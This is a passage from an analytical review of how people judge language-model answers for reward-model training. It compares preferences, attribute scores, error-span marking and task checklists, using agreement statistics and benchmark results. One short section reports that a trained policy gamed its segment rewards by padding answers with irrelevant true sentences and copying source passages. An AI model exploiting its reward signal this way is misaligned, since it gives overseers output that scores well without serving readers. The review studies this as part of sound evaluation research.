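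The order of the criteria helps least with strong answers. Two answers that both follow the instructions and contain no errors tie on the first two criteria, which leaves formatting and clarity. The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for small differences or "a matter of personal preference". In one of their examples, two correct explanations of photosynthesis differ in length and layout, and the longer one is rated better for its style, formatting and additional facts. A rater who found the extra detail unnecessary could cite the guidelines for the opposite choice, since they penalize irrelevant extra information. Another example compares two short paragraphs on renewable energy. The sample justification calls the first one better, then hedges that the two take slightly different angles and "one could consider" the first better for its additional information.

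Making people choose between two answers can still reveal differences that scores miss. Two answers may both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though most people would prefer one of them. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. They take this as evidence that comparisons separate answers more finely than ratings do.

Some of that consistency would arise by chance. Three raters choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and in a panel of five, at least three always agree. If a fifth of these pairs had five raters, random choices would give a consistent preference about 40% of the time. Some of the remaining consistency could come from the rule about choosing the shorter answer, which creates agreement without any shared view about quality. But the preferences do contain some information beyond the scores, because they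 improved reward models in a way that the scores alone did not.

### Whether the attributes are separate judgements

Raters can only score correctness and helpfulness separately if they think about the two separately. In HelpSteer2, the two scores have a correlation of 0.943, so correctness accounts for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness. In the 2023 data, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone, with a correlation of 0.8525, explained 72.7%, so the other three attributes added about 0.3 percentage points.

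The wording of the scales partly explains this. On the correctness scale, named "Correctness/Completeness" in full, an answer earns the top score only if it does everything the prompt asks and omits no necessary detail. An answer earns the top score for helpfulness if it is completely aligned with the spirit of the prompt, and few answers could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

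Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person or thing spreads to judgements of its separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more strongly correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Many were unaware that their overall liking had influenced these judgements.

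A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, including any mistakes in it, influences the separate attribute scores. A high correlation between those scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because the attributes may really go together. For example, a wrong answer is usually unhelpful.

The HelpSteer2 figures allow a rough test of this. The published scores are averages over about three raters, and averages are more reliable than single scores. If one rater's kappa with another is $\kappa$, the reliability of an average of $k$ raters is approximately

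$$R = \frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}$$

Kappa is 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, which gives the average of three raters a reliability of 0.92. If the two scales measured exactly the same quality, and each rater's errors on one were unrelated to their errors on the other, the averages would correlate at about 0.92. The observed correlation is 0.943, which is higher, as it would be if raters carried some of their errors from one scale to the other. This is suggestive evidence of a halo effect, but the difference is small and kappa only approximates reliability.

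The final filter removed samples because raters disagreed about helpfulness, yet the kappa for correctness rose by 0.078, almost as much as the 0.085 rise for helpfulness. Verbosity rose by only 0.012 and complexity by 0.011. A rater who is out of line on helpfulness therefore tends to be out of line on correctness too. This could be a halo effect, or some raters may catch an error that others miss and lower both scores.

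Complexity and verbosity look like separate judgements from helpfulness, with which they have correlations of 0.18 and 0.06. Wang and colleagues infer that length influenced raters less than in the 2023 project, where the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26. But the correlation could also be near zero if length mattered a great deal and raters wanted different amounts of it, or if the preferred length depended on the question. Verbosity was the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified in this dataset.

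The raters' own explanations fit this second reading better. They wrote a short justification for each preference, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what these discussed. The model classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity (length) and 8.0% complexity. But the raters had just scored these five attributes, which may have influenced what they wrote, so we can't tell from these figures what they would have cared about without the rubric.

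### What the scores add to a reward model

Wang and colleagues used the two kinds of judgement to compare two ways of training a reward model on the same prompts and answers. Regression training, which the first section described for HelpSteer2, reduces the squared error

$$\sum_{a}(\hat{s}_a - s_a)^2$$

where $s_a$ is the raters' score on attribute $a$ and $\hat{s}_a$ is the model's prediction. The sum can cover all five attributes or helpfulness alone. Bradley-Terry training uses the preference formula from the first section.

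The plain Bradley-Terry formula ignores how strongly raters preferred the winner. One existing variant subtracts the strength $m$ (1, 2 or 3) from the gap between the two answers' scores, so the model must put a much better answer at least that far ahead. Wang and colleagues introduced another, scaled Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the whole penalty by $m$:

$$-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

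Scaling the penalty has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference two or three times. Suppose raters call an answer "much better" and the model scores it 1 point above the other answer. The plain penalty is 0.31 and the scaled penalty is 0.94. The subtraction variant gives 2.13, which is a large penalty when the model has picked the right winner.

All the models started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model is correct when it scores the better answer higher. The Chat-Hard category compares great answers with good ones, so it is the closest to judging strong answers.

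| Training | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry on preferences | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Adding the four narrower attributes to helpfulness lowered overall accuracy on RewardBench by 0.6 points, even though Wang and colleagues combined the five outputs using the weights that scored best on RewardBench itself. They tried values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute, about four million combinations. One of these used only helpfulness, so the five-attribute model's helpfulness score by itself also did worse than the model trained only on helpfulness.

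On Chat-Hard, the five-attribute model is instead ahead by 1.3 points. This is the best evidence in these experiments that separate scores help with strong answers, but it comes from one category, and the weights had been tuned on the same benchmark. Differences of this size are also close to the sampling error. An accuracy of 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, and the error for a single category is larger.

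Wang and colleagues conclude that the data format and training method don't matter much, as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. Plain Bradley-Terry, which discards preference strength, reached only 91.5%.

The two formats did better together. Continuing to train the helpfulness model on preferences raised accuracy to 93.7%. To check that the preferences had added something, Wang and colleagues repeated the second step with pairs made from the helpfulness scores, and accuracy stayed at 92.9%. Training in the reverse order gave only 92.2%. Extrapolation then raised the best result to 94.1% without new data, by continuing the change in the model's parameters during preference training in the same direction. Wang and colleagues searched for the best distance.

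The most accurate model learned from two overall judgements, a helpfulness score for each answer and a preference between them, and from none of the four narrower attributes. This weakens the claim that separate scores produce better reward models. The rubric may still have helped by making raters read more carefully, since they had to score correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing a winner. Testing this would require a second group of raters who chose a winner without scoring first, which neither HelpSteer2 nor HelpSteer2-Preference had.

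Asking raters why they preferred an answer didn't make the models more accurate either. Wang and colleagues trained models to write a justification and then name the better answer. These models were 88.1% accurate, compared with 90.0% for models trained to name the better answer directly. The justifications were free text written for about 6,600 pairs of answers, and Wang and colleagues think more structured ones might give a different result.

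The quality of the annotation made a much bigger difference than the format. Wang and colleagues trained one Llama 3 70B model on the 2023 HelpSteer data and another on HelpSteer2, which uses the same five attributes. The first scored 66.1% on RewardBench and the second 88.8%. HelpSteer2 had several raters per answer and stricter checks, but it also had new prompts and better, more varied answers, so the rise can't all be due to the raters.

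Regression has practical advantages that an accuracy score doesn't measure. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every training example below some threshold. Bradley-Terry scores only make sense relative to other answers to the same prompt, and the best model's scores ranged from about −33 to 3 on RewardBench. Scoring attributes separately also lets a developer see that an answer is, for example, accurate but long-winded.

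### What HelpSteer3 kept

In 2025 Nvidia released two datasets under the HelpSteer3 name, both with feedback from thousands of raters on general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Neither focuses on attribute scores. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed set of dimensions may be too coarse, because a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. They asked raters to write two to ten sentences of feedback on each answer. The first sentence had to say whether the answer was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so the feedback still included an overall rating on a five-point scale.

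A second group of people then edited the answers to follow the feedback. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most raters had called perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to improve, so this method is little help in choosing between two excellent answers. They also wanted feedback from three people per answer because different raters may notice different weaknesses even when their overall verdicts are similar. If the argument for decomposition is right, we would expect the opposite, with raters agreeing on the parts and differing over the whole.

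The other dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has 40,476 pairs, each with a preference and a justification of one or two sentences. Nvidia's guidelines still tell raters to score each answer on five scales before ranking the two, but the reward models in the paper learn from the preferences. The paper compares the raters' kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for the earlier preferences. The comparison is unclear because the paper's table lists 9,125 pairs for the earlier dataset, which includes the split pairs, while the kappa of 0.878 excludes them.

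One of the original arguments for attribute scores was that a model which predicts verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tests its preference-only models on RM-Bench, which inserts an error into a correct answer to create a wrong one, then varies the length and formatting of both. A model trained on the English-language pairs preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. Length still misled the model, even though its training data came from raters who had scored verbosity.

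A model trained only on the multilingual pairs fell much less in the same test, from 84.7% to 78.3%. So a reward model can become less sensitive to length without learning any attribute scores. The paper includes no model trained on attribute scores for the same answers, so we can't tell whether they would reduce this sensitivity further.

The coding pairs show how much a model's judgments depend on the rating guidelines. Nvidia instructed raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. A model trained only on these pairs chose the correct program 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which only correctness counts and guessing would give 50%. On RM-Bench, its accuracy was 94.0% when the correct answer also had the advantage in length or formatting, and 52.2% when the wrong answer did. Wang and colleagues suggest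 that the model may be useful in real software work, where comments and style matter.

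## Marking errors in sentences and spans

Error marks show developers where an answer goes wrong, which a correctness score does not. People who disagree about how good an answer is may still agree that one of its sentences is false.

### Three kinds of error at three lengths

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected error marks and overall preferences from the same raters on the same task. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions in a paragraph, using a set of Wikipedia passages. The answers came from T5-large, a small model that had learned from 1,000 human-written examples. Raters looked for three kinds of error:

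- text that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, recorded for each sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence that ends at a comma or semicolon)
- facts that contradict the passages or don't appear in them, recorded for each sentence
- missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole

In one example, the question is which three gases are most common in Earth's atmosphere. The answer opens by explaining that gravity holds the atmosphere in place, which is irrelevant, and names carbon dioxide as the third gas, which is false. It also leaves out argon, the correct third gas. An overall preference would record only whether the answer won or lost, without identifying these errors.

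Two raters marked the same 300 answers. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, so Wu and colleagues measured agreement on larger units and used the results to choose the three lengths above. The table gives their agreement percentages and my rough estimates of kappa, which assume that both raters found errors at the rate in the published labels.

| Kind of error | Unit | Agreement | Share of units with the error | Estimated kappa |
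|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

The 0.82 estimate is the least certain. Raters did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, and the published count leaves out sentences whose only error was of that kind. If there were as many of those sentences as clean ones, the estimate would fall to about 0.74.

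Wu and colleagues write that raters agreed more on each kind of error than on pairwise preferences, because the definitions are more concrete. They publish no agreement figure for the preferences, so readers can't check the claim or the size of the difference.

The setup also made agreement easier. Raters saw a human-written reference answer, and the guidelines counted background information as essential only if the reference used it. This settled in advance how much detail an answer should have, the question that most often divided raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The researchers also picked 15 raters from about 70 applicants by reviewing their trial work. The same people gave the preferences with the same reference in view, so neither the reference nor the rater selection favors one format over the other. But the kappas would probably be lower for open-ended requests with no reference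 answer.

### Training a model on the marks

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each kind of error. The policy, the model that writes the answers, then received a reward at the end of every segment instead of a single score at the end of the answer. The reward for the token (word or word fragment) $a_t$ at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

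The index $k$ runs over the three kinds of error and $j$ over the segments of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $T_j^k$ is the position where a segment ends, so the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. $R_k$ is the reward model's output and $w_k$ is its weight. The last term, with strength $\beta$, penalizes the policy $P_\theta$ for drifting from its starting version $P_{\text{init}}$, where $s_t$ is the text so far. For relevance and facts, $R_k$ is +1 if the reward model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. For completeness, $R_k$ is a score for the whole answer. The usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

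A separate experiment trained GPT-2 large, an older model, with rewards from an existing toxicity detector and no new human ratings. The detector gave a reward either once per output or after every sentence. The average toxicity score was 0.130 with one reward per output and 0.081 with one per sentence, and the text was also more fluent with the more frequent rewards. Locating errors can therefore help training even when the definition of an error stays the same.

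On question answering, the completeness reward model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that overall judgements are more ambiguous and subjective. But the two accuracies measure different things, because nobody compared the answers in the completeness pairs. The researchers built those pairs in three steps:

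1. Raters had rewritten each faulty answer to correct it. A program matched every piece of the corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages.
2. The program did the same for four new answers from the model.
3. It called one answer more complete than another if its matched sentences fitted those of the corrected answer better.

The labels therefore follow a fixed rule about word overlap, which a model can learn more easily than the opinions of 15 people. Inconsistent preferences don't fully explain the preference model's 57.2% accuracy. If these raters agreed as often as InstructGPT's (72.6%) and each made random errors at the same rate, a perfect model could still match about 84% of their choices. The preference model fell far short of that, perhaps because four answers from one small model are hard to tell apart.

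The other two reward models classify segments. The relevance model was right on 69.6% of sub-sentences and the factual model on 77.8% of sentences. About 68% of the labelled sentences had no factual error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would probably score close to 68%. The researchers read 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, all of which concerned background information related to the question that some raters had accepted and others had marked as irrelevant. This looks a lot like the dispute over verbosity, with one side's preference recorded as an error.

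The same raters then judged the policies' answers to 200 test questions. They found fewer errors of each kind in answers from the policy trained on error marks than in those from the policy trained on preferences. They rated its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5% and tied in 71%. On overall quality, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of comparisons and the other policy's in 24.5%, with 45% tied.

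The overall result, 61 wins against 49, is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur nearly 30% of the time if the policies were equally good. For the completeness result, 39 wins against 19, the chance is only about 1%. So training on error marks reduced the errors that the marks describe, but it's unclear whether people liked the answers more. The comparison also favors error marking in one respect, since those raters rewrote each answer as well as marking it, and the completeness model learned from the rewrites.

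Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance while keeping the other two weights fixed. The scores below come from the reward models. For relevance and facts, each score is the share of segments that the model predicts to be free of errors.

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
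| 0.2 | 110 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

The formula may explain why length changed. Suppose the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas. With the usual weights, it loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for facts, a net gain of 0.2. The net gain falls to 0.1 if the relevance weight is 0.4 and rises to 0.3 if it is 0.2. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the average length on a different set of questions rose from 102 to 179, as the policy copied large parts of the passages.

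Even if raters agreed on every error, a person who wants a quick reply would choose the first of these three policies, and a person who wants background would choose the third. The researchers chose the usual weights to let all three rewards rise during training, so those weights aren't evidence of what readers want.

### Error marks in machine translation

Translation researchers have more experience with error marking, and their best systems were already strong when they adopted it. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) on English–German and Chinese–English translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. Professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment of one or more sentences. They gave each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and one of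 three severities:

- Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader and cost 5 points.
- Minor errors are noticeable but don't mislead anyone. They cost 1 point, or 0.1 for punctuation.
- Neutral marks record the reviewer's own preferences and cost nothing.

Each major error adds 5 points to a translation's score and each minor error adds 1, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7 and a perfect one scores 0. A segment too garbled to analyze gets 25 points, the maximum. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with a clear separation between them, though a stable ranking could still fail to reflect what readers care about.

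Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals rate each of the same translations as a whole, from 0 to 6. To compare agreement, they sorted the MQM scores into seven bins. On English–German, raters' agreement averaged 0.584 for MQM and 0.304 for whole-segment ratings. On Chinese–English, it averaged 0.412 and 0.169. This is the clearest result in favor of error marking, because both groups were professionals rating the same translations.

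The bins make it hard to tell how much of the gain applies to strong translations. The first bin holds scores of exactly 0 and the next holds everything up to 5, so a trivial punctuation slip and a major mistranslation fall in the same bin. The average score for each English–German system was below 3, so for most of these segments the figure probably measures whether two raters agree on whether there is any error. The neutral category also helps, since raters can record a matter of taste without affecting the score.

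Freitag and colleagues argue that a detailed scheme becomes necessary as systems get closer in quality. In one of their examples, two Chinese–English systems differ by only 0.04 on the 0–6 scale, while their MQM scores in the results table are 5.19 and 5.48. But MQM scores are also more spread out. The eight machine systems cover a range of 0.14 points on the 0–6 scale and 0.82 on MQM, so the gap between the two systems is roughly a third of the range on both.

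Raters also differed in how strict they were. The six English–German raters had average scores between 1.69 and 2.45, and one of them used the "awkward style" category much less than the others.

Strictness differs much more between groups of raters. For *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) hired new MQM professionals to re-mark some English–German translations from the 2023 competition. The original raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new ones marked 0.53. Both groups used the same scheme, so the researchers attribute the difference mainly to the raters. Two developers could therefore use the same error categories and severities and still get error counts that differ by a factor of six.

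Kocmi and colleagues tested the simpler method named in their paper's title. Raters highlight errors as minor or major, without categories, and then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the overall score more careful. They ran the method with two groups of raters and compared it with MQM.

| Agreement between groups | Error Span Annotation | MQM |
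|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores (Pearson) | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau-c) | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| How often one group marked an error in a segment where the other had | 66.6% | 40.1% |

The simpler method does better on these figures, but the comparison is uneven. The same team ran both rounds of Error Span Annotation, whereas the MQM column shows how well their raters agreed with the original ones, who used different software and saw the documents in a different order. The team also couldn't rerun the competition's plain 0–100 ratings, so the study doesn't show whether marking errors first makes overall scores agree more.

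When MQM raters marked the same translations again two months later, only 29.3% of their errors overlapped, even by a single character, with one they had marked before. The share fell to 11.6% when severity and category also had to match. Raters probably notice different flaws on different days or change their minds about whether a flaw is worth marking, since stable personal taste can't explain the inconsistency.

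Overall scores seem to reflect some errors that raters don't mark. Kocmi and colleagues planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Raters using Error Span Annotation highlighted the planted error only 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. Scores calculated from the marks alone also matched the original MQM scores less well than the raters' own scores (rank correlations of 0.170 against 0.227 for one group, and 0.236 against 0.250 for the other). So marking errors works better as preparation for an overall judgement than as a substitute for one, at least in this study.

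### Labelling clauses instead of whole summaries

Error marks can differ from overall ratings in two ways: they split quality into kinds, and they split the text into pieces. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, changed only the second. Every rater judged faithfulness, meaning whether a summary contains claims that its source does not support. Some gave one rating for a whole summary of about 200 words, and others answered yes or no for each clause. The score of a summary is then the share of its clauses that are faithful:

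$$F_{\text{summ}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} F_c, \qquad F_c \in \{0,1\}$$

where $C$ is the set of clauses and $F_c$ is 1 if the rater finds clause $c$ faithful.

The study used 120 summaries, each judged by three raters per method. Some summarized science fiction stories (the SQuALITY dataset) and the rest summarized biomedical articles from PubMed. The researchers measured agreement by the standard deviation of the three raters' scores on a 100-point scale, so a lower number means closer agreement.

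| Summaries | Whole-summary rating | Clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The spread between raters fell by almost half, but averaging over clauses would reduce it even if raters agreed only by chance. If raters tossed a coin for each of 20 clauses in a summary, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, lower than the 18.5 for real people rating whole stories. A small spread between raters is useful only if it is small compared with the real differences between summaries.

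Krishna and colleagues have better evidence than the spread. They correlated the human scores with several automatic measures of summary quality, and on PubMed the average uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 with clause labels and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Compressing the scores into a narrower range would not change a correlation, so the clause labels do seem to contain more information about which summaries are faithful. The two methods ranked the systems in the same order. But for SQuALITY, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier project with different raters, so some of the gain there could be due to the change in raters.

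Labelling only a random half of the clauses also reduced the raters' work, and the resulting scores still had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores from the full set.

The gain was smallest for summaries with less copying. A rater can check a copied clause by finding it in the source, but must judge whether the source implies a paraphrase. The method may also reward copying. One PubMed system, LongT5, copied so much of its source text that its summaries scored higher for faithfulness than the human-written ones.

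Krishna and colleagues gave every clause the same weight, though they note that some clauses matter more than others. A summary loses as much for getting a minor character's job wrong as for getting the story's ending wrong. A rater judging the whole summary would probably weigh these errors differently. Raters would also disagree about how much worse one error is than the other, and equal weights hide that disagreement.

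### When there are few errors left to mark

T5-large made errors in nearly half of its sub-sentences, so the agreement in Wu and colleagues' study is mostly agreement about weak answers. A simple model of two raters suggests what would happen with stronger ones. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of segments really contain an error and that each rater independently mislabels a share $e$ of all segments. Each rater then marks a share $p = \pi(1-e) + (1-\pi)e$ as faulty, and

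$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(1-2e)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Agreement of 83% on sub-sentences corresponds to $e \approx 0.094$. With errors in about half of the segments, this gives the kappa of 0.66 estimated above. If the same raters, with the same $e$, judged a much better model with errors in only 5% of its segments, they would still agree 83% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.27. Two thirds of their marks would be on text without errors. Real raters might be more careful when errors are rare, or they might look harder for faults because they were hired to find them.

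*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human marks on the 2023 competition data. The overlap between spans had an F1 score of at most 0.51. F1 combines the share of each rater's marks that match the other's, and 1 means a perfect match. Agreement was lower for minor errors than for major ones. In near-perfect translations that ran over several paragraphs, raters often disagreed about whether a subtle imperfection counted as an error, and therefore about whether the translation was free of errors.

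Some researchers respond by using a different statistic. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels that a language model had assigned to records of AI systems doing research. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was low because they accepted most of the labels as correct. The paper therefore also reports a PABAK of 0.853, calculated by setting chance agreement at 50%. Because PABAK depends only on the percentage agreement, it would be 0.66 for both weak and strong answers in the model above, even though most of the marks on the strong answers are false alarms.

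*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of text that a language model extracted from court rulings, has the same problem with ratings from 1 to 5, so the researchers rely mainly on AC2, a measure related to AC1. Two raters gave identical scores for one quality only 64.3% of the time, yet AC2 was 0.93. That is reasonable evidence that both raters thought the texts were good, but not that they could rank them.

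Span marking also needs an agreement measure that accounts for where each span begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a "unitizing" task, in which raters decide whether an error exists and where its boundaries are. The paper therefore adds a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic, designed for spans that raters draw freely.

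Another option is to give each document a second pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), an expert receives a finished set of marks and can delete, change or add to them. The first set can come from the same person, another rater or an automatic system. A second pass could catch errors that the first missed, and missed errors seem to be a large part of the problem, since raters seldom repeat their own marks. But a second rater who starts from the first rater's marks is not independent, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

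Language models don't yet provide a neutral standard for how strictly to mark errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), no model's error marks on summaries agreed with people's as closely as two groups of people agreed with each other. GPT-4o marked too many errors and o3-mini too few. When models were told to be more lenient and given an example of a correct mark, they marked more errors. Newer models may do better, but somebody would still have to decide how small a flaw should count.

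Marking errors more strictly doesn't help when the better answer has merits that the other lacks. Freitag and colleagues assume that any score for a translation rests, at least implicitly, on a list of its errors and imperfections. This is plausible for translation, where the source text determines what the output should contain. But one chatbot explanation may be better than another because it has a well-chosen example or a clearer order, and a rater would find no faulty words to highlight in the worse one.

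Wu and colleagues come closest to this problem when they deal with missing information, and there they did not rely on error marks alone. They trained the completeness model on comparisons between pairs of answers because earlier work had found comparisons more reliable than error labels for judging a whole text. They also had raters compare answers directly when testing the trained policies for completeness.

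## Checklists written for each task

A fixed attribute such as correctness has to suit every prompt, so each rater has to work out what a correct answer to a particular prompt would contain. With a checklist, one person works this out in advance for all the raters. Chen and colleagues write that checklists emerge naturally for instruction-following and factual accuracy, where a grader can verify each item objectively. Researchers now also use them for business advice and research reports, which have no single right answer.

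Graders who apply the same checklist may agree closely even if two experts would have written very different checklists. Most studies measure only how well the graders agree.

### A checklist for a grocery chain

For the benchmark *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) hired 47 people with business experience in Europe. They wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work, each with a checklist of five to ten criteria. In one example, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo for the supervisory board, which has set targets for revenue and for EBITDA, a measure of operating profit. The memo has to recommend one of three options: 300 new stores in northern Italy, a joint venture with an Italian supermarket, or investment in the German stores with a small Italian trial. Here is the author's checklist in shortened form:

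1. Recommends one option, or a hybrid of two, and gives reasons for rejecting the others
2. Estimates what Italy will add to revenue and EBITDA in five years and relates this to the board's targets
3. Weighs economic benefits against the reputational and political risks of job cuts
4. Names the three to five biggest risks and a response to each
5. Gives capital spending and EBITDA at the end of year five
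6. Breaks capital spending down into its main components
7. Compares labor costs with and without entry into Italy
8. Compares revenue, margin, capital spending, labor costs and EBITDA with staying out of Italy

Any grader can check the first item, but the third requires a judgment about how much discussion counts as weighing the risks. Some items also go beyond the prompt, which mentions neither job cuts nor a comparison with staying out of Italy, so another expert might have left them out. The checklist omits the prompt's single-page requirement.

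Graders marked each item as a hit, a partial hit (worth half a point) or a miss. They also scored five attributes from 1 to 5. Two graders independently judged the same memo, written by a language model:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | 5 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Actionability | 5 | 2 |
| Communication | 5 | 2 |
| Fit to the local market | 4 | 1 |
| Checklist | 2 out of 8 | 1.5 out of 8 |

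The two graders differ by half a point on the checklist, but their average attribute scores are 4.2 and 1.8. Grader A apparently thought a memo could be very good without most of the items on the list. Anyone who saw only the checklist scores would think the graders had the same opinion of the memo.

### Graders who share a checklist

The comparison by Arnal and colleagues was unusually fair because the same people judged the same answers in all three formats. For each question, two graders with experience in the relevant field read anonymous answers from six models, scored the attributes, marked the checklist and ranked the answers by preference. This took about five hours per question.

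Arnal and colleagues turned the attribute and checklist scores into rankings as well, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of answers in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and a tau of 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is $(1+\tau)/2$, which gives the approximate percentages in the last column.

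| Rankings compared | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, by preference | 0.34 | 67% |
| Two graders, by attribute scores | 0.35 | 68% |
| Two graders, by checklist | 0.43 | 72% |
| One grader, preference and attribute scores | 0.77 | 89% |
| One grader, preference and checklist | 0.67 | 84% |
| One grader, checklist and attribute scores | 0.68 | 84% |

Graders agreed no more when they scored attributes separately than when they said which answers they preferred, much as in HelpSteer2. They agreed more when they used the checklist, and with 413 questions the difference is unlikely to be chance, though it is modest. Of the 15 pairs that six answers form, two graders would order about 10 the same way by preference and about 10.7 by checklist.

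Checklists appear to have a bigger advantage in the raw scores, where two graders' checklist scores had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for their attribute scores. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in strictness, since a lenient grader raises the attribute scores of all six answers without changing their order. Checklist scores also vary a lot from question to question, so graders can get a high correlation by agreeing on which questions are hard. Neither effect helps in choosing between two answers to the same question.

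Arnal and colleagues conclude that checklist results depend less on the particular evaluator than the "purely subjective metrics" do. Individual graders' preferences followed their own attribute scores more closely than their own checklist marks, and in about one pair in six they preferred the answer that had done worse on the checklist. The attribute scores and preferences probably both reflect the grader's overall impression, whereas the checklist reflects what the question's author thought important, which may be why graders agree more on checklists.

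The team's process for producing the checklists increased the author's influence. A language model screened out questions whose wording gave away checklist items. Authors then had to rewrite the question or the checklist until another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the criteria, which took about 30 attempts on average. This favors criteria that are hard to predict from the question, some of which other experts might not have thought of either.

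It also affects the benchmark's comparison between people and models. For 33 questions, the authors wrote their own ideal answers, and other experts graded them without knowing who had written them. These answers met 94.9% of the criteria, while those from the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 54.8%. The gap was much smaller on the attribute scales, at 4.33 against 4.04. People would be expected to do well on a checklist they wrote themselves. The graders also ranked the human answers first 74% of the time, so the human advantage wasn't only a matter of matching the checklist. However, graders who had just marked a checklist may have leaned towards the answer that covered it.

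EuroExec is only partly a test of strong answers. Across all 413 questions, the models met between 37.8% and 61.9% of the criteria, so graders were often comparing answers with obvious gaps.

Language models still differ in strictness when they grade with yes/no criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models apply the same expert-written checklists, with 931 criteria in total, to reports from three AI research tools. The models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, a kappa of 0.53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's tool 0.620 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.771, but both ranked the three tools in the same order.

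The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. This may matter for strong answers, which probably all list the obvious points and differ in the quality of their analysis.

### Experts writing checklists for the same task

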